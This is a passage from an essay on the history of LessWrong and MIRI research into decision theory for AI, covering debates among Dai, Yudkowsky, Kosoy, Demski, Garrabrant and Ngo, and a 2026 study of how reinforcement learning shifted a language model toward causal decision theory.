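By 2018, Yudkowsky was also giving a reason to study LDT that did not depend on the Ultimatum Game. He argued that even people who planned to build a limited CDT agent should understand LDT as a margin of safety, because it would show them which kinds of thought to keep the agent away from. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting algorithm. He would trust someone who understood the more complicated quicksort and chose mergesort because it was easier to debug, but not someone who chose mergesort because it was the best method they could grasp.

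### Could the AI have done it?

In the mid-2020s Eli Tyre asked on LessWrong why the early Singularity Institute had thought it needed to solve decision theory before building an AI. Dai had recently described the concern as a fear of catastrophe if an AI gave in to threats from distant agents or could not cooperate with other AIs. This surprised Tyre because the institute had expected most parts of a seed AI to be flawed at first and had relied on the AI to find and replace them. He didn't see why the AI could not notice the weaknesses in its decision theory, as the institute's researchers had, and fix those too.

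Dai replied with a collection of older statements, including the exchange with Cohen. In one, also from 2018, Yudkowsky wrote that CDT develops into the "weirder" Son-of-CDT rather than FDT. Self-improvement would therefore not necessarily produce the decision theory people want, any more than it would produce the goals they want. Dai also found Yudkowsky's 2012 comment against asking an AI to solve philosophical problems that its makers could not. These statements answer Tyre only if the AI judges each change by its existing decision theory. Dai distinguished such an AI from one that could step back and do philosophy, and he was not sure why the institute had not aimed for the second kind.

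He did think that an AI might do philosophy badly. It probably would not settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT, but it might make a subtler mistake, such as simulating another agent for too long. That mistake lets a person demand $9 from a superintelligence. Dai called this a commitment race, in which each side has a reason to commit before the other does.

Other participants disagreed about whether intelligent agents would end up with the same decision theory. One thought decision theories were more like values than beliefs about facts. On this view, CDT and EDT agents would both rewrite themselves to cooperate with future copies, but their successors would still differ, and nothing would make them converge. An AI might therefore need to avoid acting on decision theories that people would not endorse, and help people work out which ones they would endorse.

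Another participant called this extremely unlikely, since greater intelligence should at least lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. When others pointed out the limits of CDT's successor, this participant compared decision theories to prior probabilities. Evidence brings most priors together, but it can never move someone who assigns a possibility zero probability. Agents might similarly fall into a few classes, with most real minds in one of them, but nobody had studied this enough to know.

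The same participant thought decision theory was already useful for predicting what many copies of an AI would do when they tried to coordinate, and said it came up in nearly every conversation they had about AI safety or strategy. A critic replied that such predictions required only the basic ideas and knowledge of which decision theories AIs would actually use, not a new theory designed for extreme cases. The participant answered that even clever people disagreed about the supposedly basic ideas, and that mathematicians often find extreme cases easier than ordinary ones. The participant would have put quite a lot of effort into decision theory in MIRI's position fifteen years earlier, in case it turned out to be fairly easy, though so far it had not.

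That last argument is the most convincing retrospective defence in the thread, because it does not require anyone to have known in 2009 which problems an AI would face. A small effort on a problem that might matter can be reasonable even if it fails. The argument supports trying decision theory early more than it supports continuing for a decade.

Another participant replied that decision theory was where two larger MIRI projects overlapped. One was to describe agents that could approve of their own successors, and the other was to describe agents that were part of the world they reasoned about. Both kinds of agent need a way to evaluate their own choices. This account is closer than Tyre's to the reasons the institute's staff gave GiveWell in 2011, and it does not involve threats from distant agents.

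### Founder effects

In 2025 Dai gave a less flattering explanation. He listed three of what he called Yudkowsky's founder effects on AI safety, habits the field had taken from its founder that still seemed harmful. The first was the plan to race to build a Friendly AI before someone built an unfriendly one. The second was the belief that metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, was already solved, and that the content of human values could be left for later. Decision theory still had to be solved, which made it the field's most important open philosophical problem. The third was the belief that academic philosophers were bad at their jobs but that their problems weren't very hard, so alignment researchers could solve whatever they needed while building the AI.

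Dai said that he had argued against the first from the beginning, and to some extent against the others, but perhaps not hard enough because he had benefited. The community treated his existing ideas about decision theory as centrally important and took him seriously. His account is more believable because he was criticising a ranking that had raised his own standing. It is also the only one here that explains why decision theory outranked other philosophical questions, such as the nature of human values. But it does not show that Yudkowsky's influence was the only cause. In 2009 Yudkowsky called decision theory the one part of Friendly AI that he could hand to other people, and a year later Nesov recommended it because he hoped it would help define human preferences.

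Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, disagreed with most of Dai's list. She thought people did need to race to build a Friendly AI, by which she meant solving alignment as fast as possible and cooperating with others trying to do so. Government restrictions might buy time, but she thought the final solution had to come from technical research. She also thought philosophers had lacked the right tools, which theoretical computer science now supplied, and were not unusually bad at their work.

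She also rejected Dai's division between metaethics and decision theory. She argued that values matter because of what they do inside an agent, and that decisions make sense only in relation to what the agent wants, so a theory of agents has to cover both, along with beliefs and learning. She thought researchers could fail by dismissing puzzles such as Newcomb's problem too quickly, or by rejecting every half-formed idea for lacking perfect foundations.

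One critic thought Kosoy's approach would lose whatever made the philosophical problems matter to people and leave only formal exercises. In his view, choosing a formalism amounts to redefining the question so that the formalism answers it. Another commenter defended the distinction Kosoy rejected by imagining two AIs that have to divide the resources of space while each can threaten a world war. Even if both know exactly what they value, they still need a way to bargain. The example is a good reason to keep decision theory as a separate subject, but it doesn't show that people should have studied it before values.

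Dai compared AI companies that employed almost no professional philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with only engineers. If philosophy is as hard as this comparison implies, the lack of competent philosophers is a reason to delay advanced AI, and also to doubt that a few people on a blog could have finished decision theory in time.

### What became of MIRI's research

For several years MIRI concentrated on research of this kind. In early 2013, having already handed over its annual conference and its rationality training to other organisations, it decided to put less effort into outreach and turn to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Dai later recalled that by 2016 it was moving away from an AI that would carry out humanity's considered wishes and towards a limited one that would perform a single decisive task. MIRI later admitted publicly that a research programme it had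 begun in 2017 had also "largely failed". From 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main aim became an international halt to progress towards AI more intelligent than people.

MIRI's researchers had not settled decision theory by about 2021. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records a conversation from around that time between people at MIRI and two philosophers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded MIRI. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI described three choices: whether an agent should think of itself as an algorithm or as a physical object, whether it should reason causally or evidentially, and whether it should update on what it observes. His colleague Abram Demski thought that nearly everyone who had studied the matter agreed on the first, accepting that an agent controls the policy of all agents that sufficiently resemble it. The other two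 questions were still open.

Demski had at times thought that updatelessness was doomed, because nobody could say which prior an agent should go back to. Garrabrant was inclined to think that an updateless form of EDT was right for an ideal reasoner, but that a real agent could fail catastrophically if it acted as though it were ideal. Even the old contrast between CDT and EDT had become less clear. Demski argued that an EDT agent that learns from experience will eventually take both boxes if Omega knows no more about the agent's choices than the agent does, because the agent's knowledge of its own choice then makes the prediction uninformative. If Omega knows more than the agent, both an EDT agent and a suitably designed CDT agent will learn to take one box.

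The agreement on the first question also left a practical problem unsolved. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how many extra votes his candidate would get if he voted, counting people who resembled him. Demski said he would estimate how strongly their decisions correlated with his own. But few voters think about decision theory, so someone whose vote depended on this question would belong to a very small group and should usually act as if he controlled just one vote. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, thought nobody had written up theories such as TDT and UDT precisely enough to tell whether they were real rivals to CDT and EDT.

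Bensinger also reported that the 2017 paper introduced FDT with causal graphs because MIRI wanted to explain its ideas to philosophers gradually and thought this version would be easier to follow. According to Soares, Dai declined to be a co-author partly because he did not accept the emphasis on causal graphs. So MIRI and Dai, who invented UDT, still disagreed about how to work out what follows from an agent's output. In 2009, UDT had left this to an unexplained mathematical intuition.

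In 2026 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had joined DeepMind in 2018, began a retrospective on alignment research that defended this kind of work. He thought the field had mostly given up looking for deep scientific theories and settled for improving existing systems, which had helped make AI more powerful. He called agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aimed at scientific progress, and so the only one he could recommend without reservations. He counted Yudkowsky's and Dai's work on decision theory and cooperation through Löb's theorem among the community's deep insights, but admitted that nobody had yet built on them in ways that made their depth obvious.

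A commenter thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those of physics, and that studying human minds would be more useful. Ngo answered that people might have said the same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin. This is a fair reply to anyone who rules out such a theory, but it gives no reason to expect decision theory to lead to one. Another reader asked what discovery about agents could help with alignment without also helping people build more powerful AI. Ngo said he had some intuitions about this but still had to explain them.

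Dai objected to the favourable picture of MIRI, which had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Ngo replied that the plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents rather than train large systems that nobody understood. If that step failed, the team would have had nothing to build.

Slepnev, who had written the first program to cooperate by proving facts about its opponent, did not accept Ngo's praise of agent foundations. He saw little connection between the field and the alignment of the AIs that people were building by then, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". He left others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige. His own results were among those Ngo praised, so he had less reason than most to play down the field's importance.

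The 2026 paper *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* suggests a connection that Slepnev's remark leaves out. Researchers trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a twin, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others. Afterward the model favored CDT more, even when discussing decision theory in the abstract, and seemed slightly less favorable toward LessWrong. The researchers called this an initial demonstration and wanted to measure the effect in more realistic training. If the effect holds up, developers will have a reason to track which decision theory their models learn, but they can test for that with the psychological twins that Lewis and others discussed long before LessWrong.
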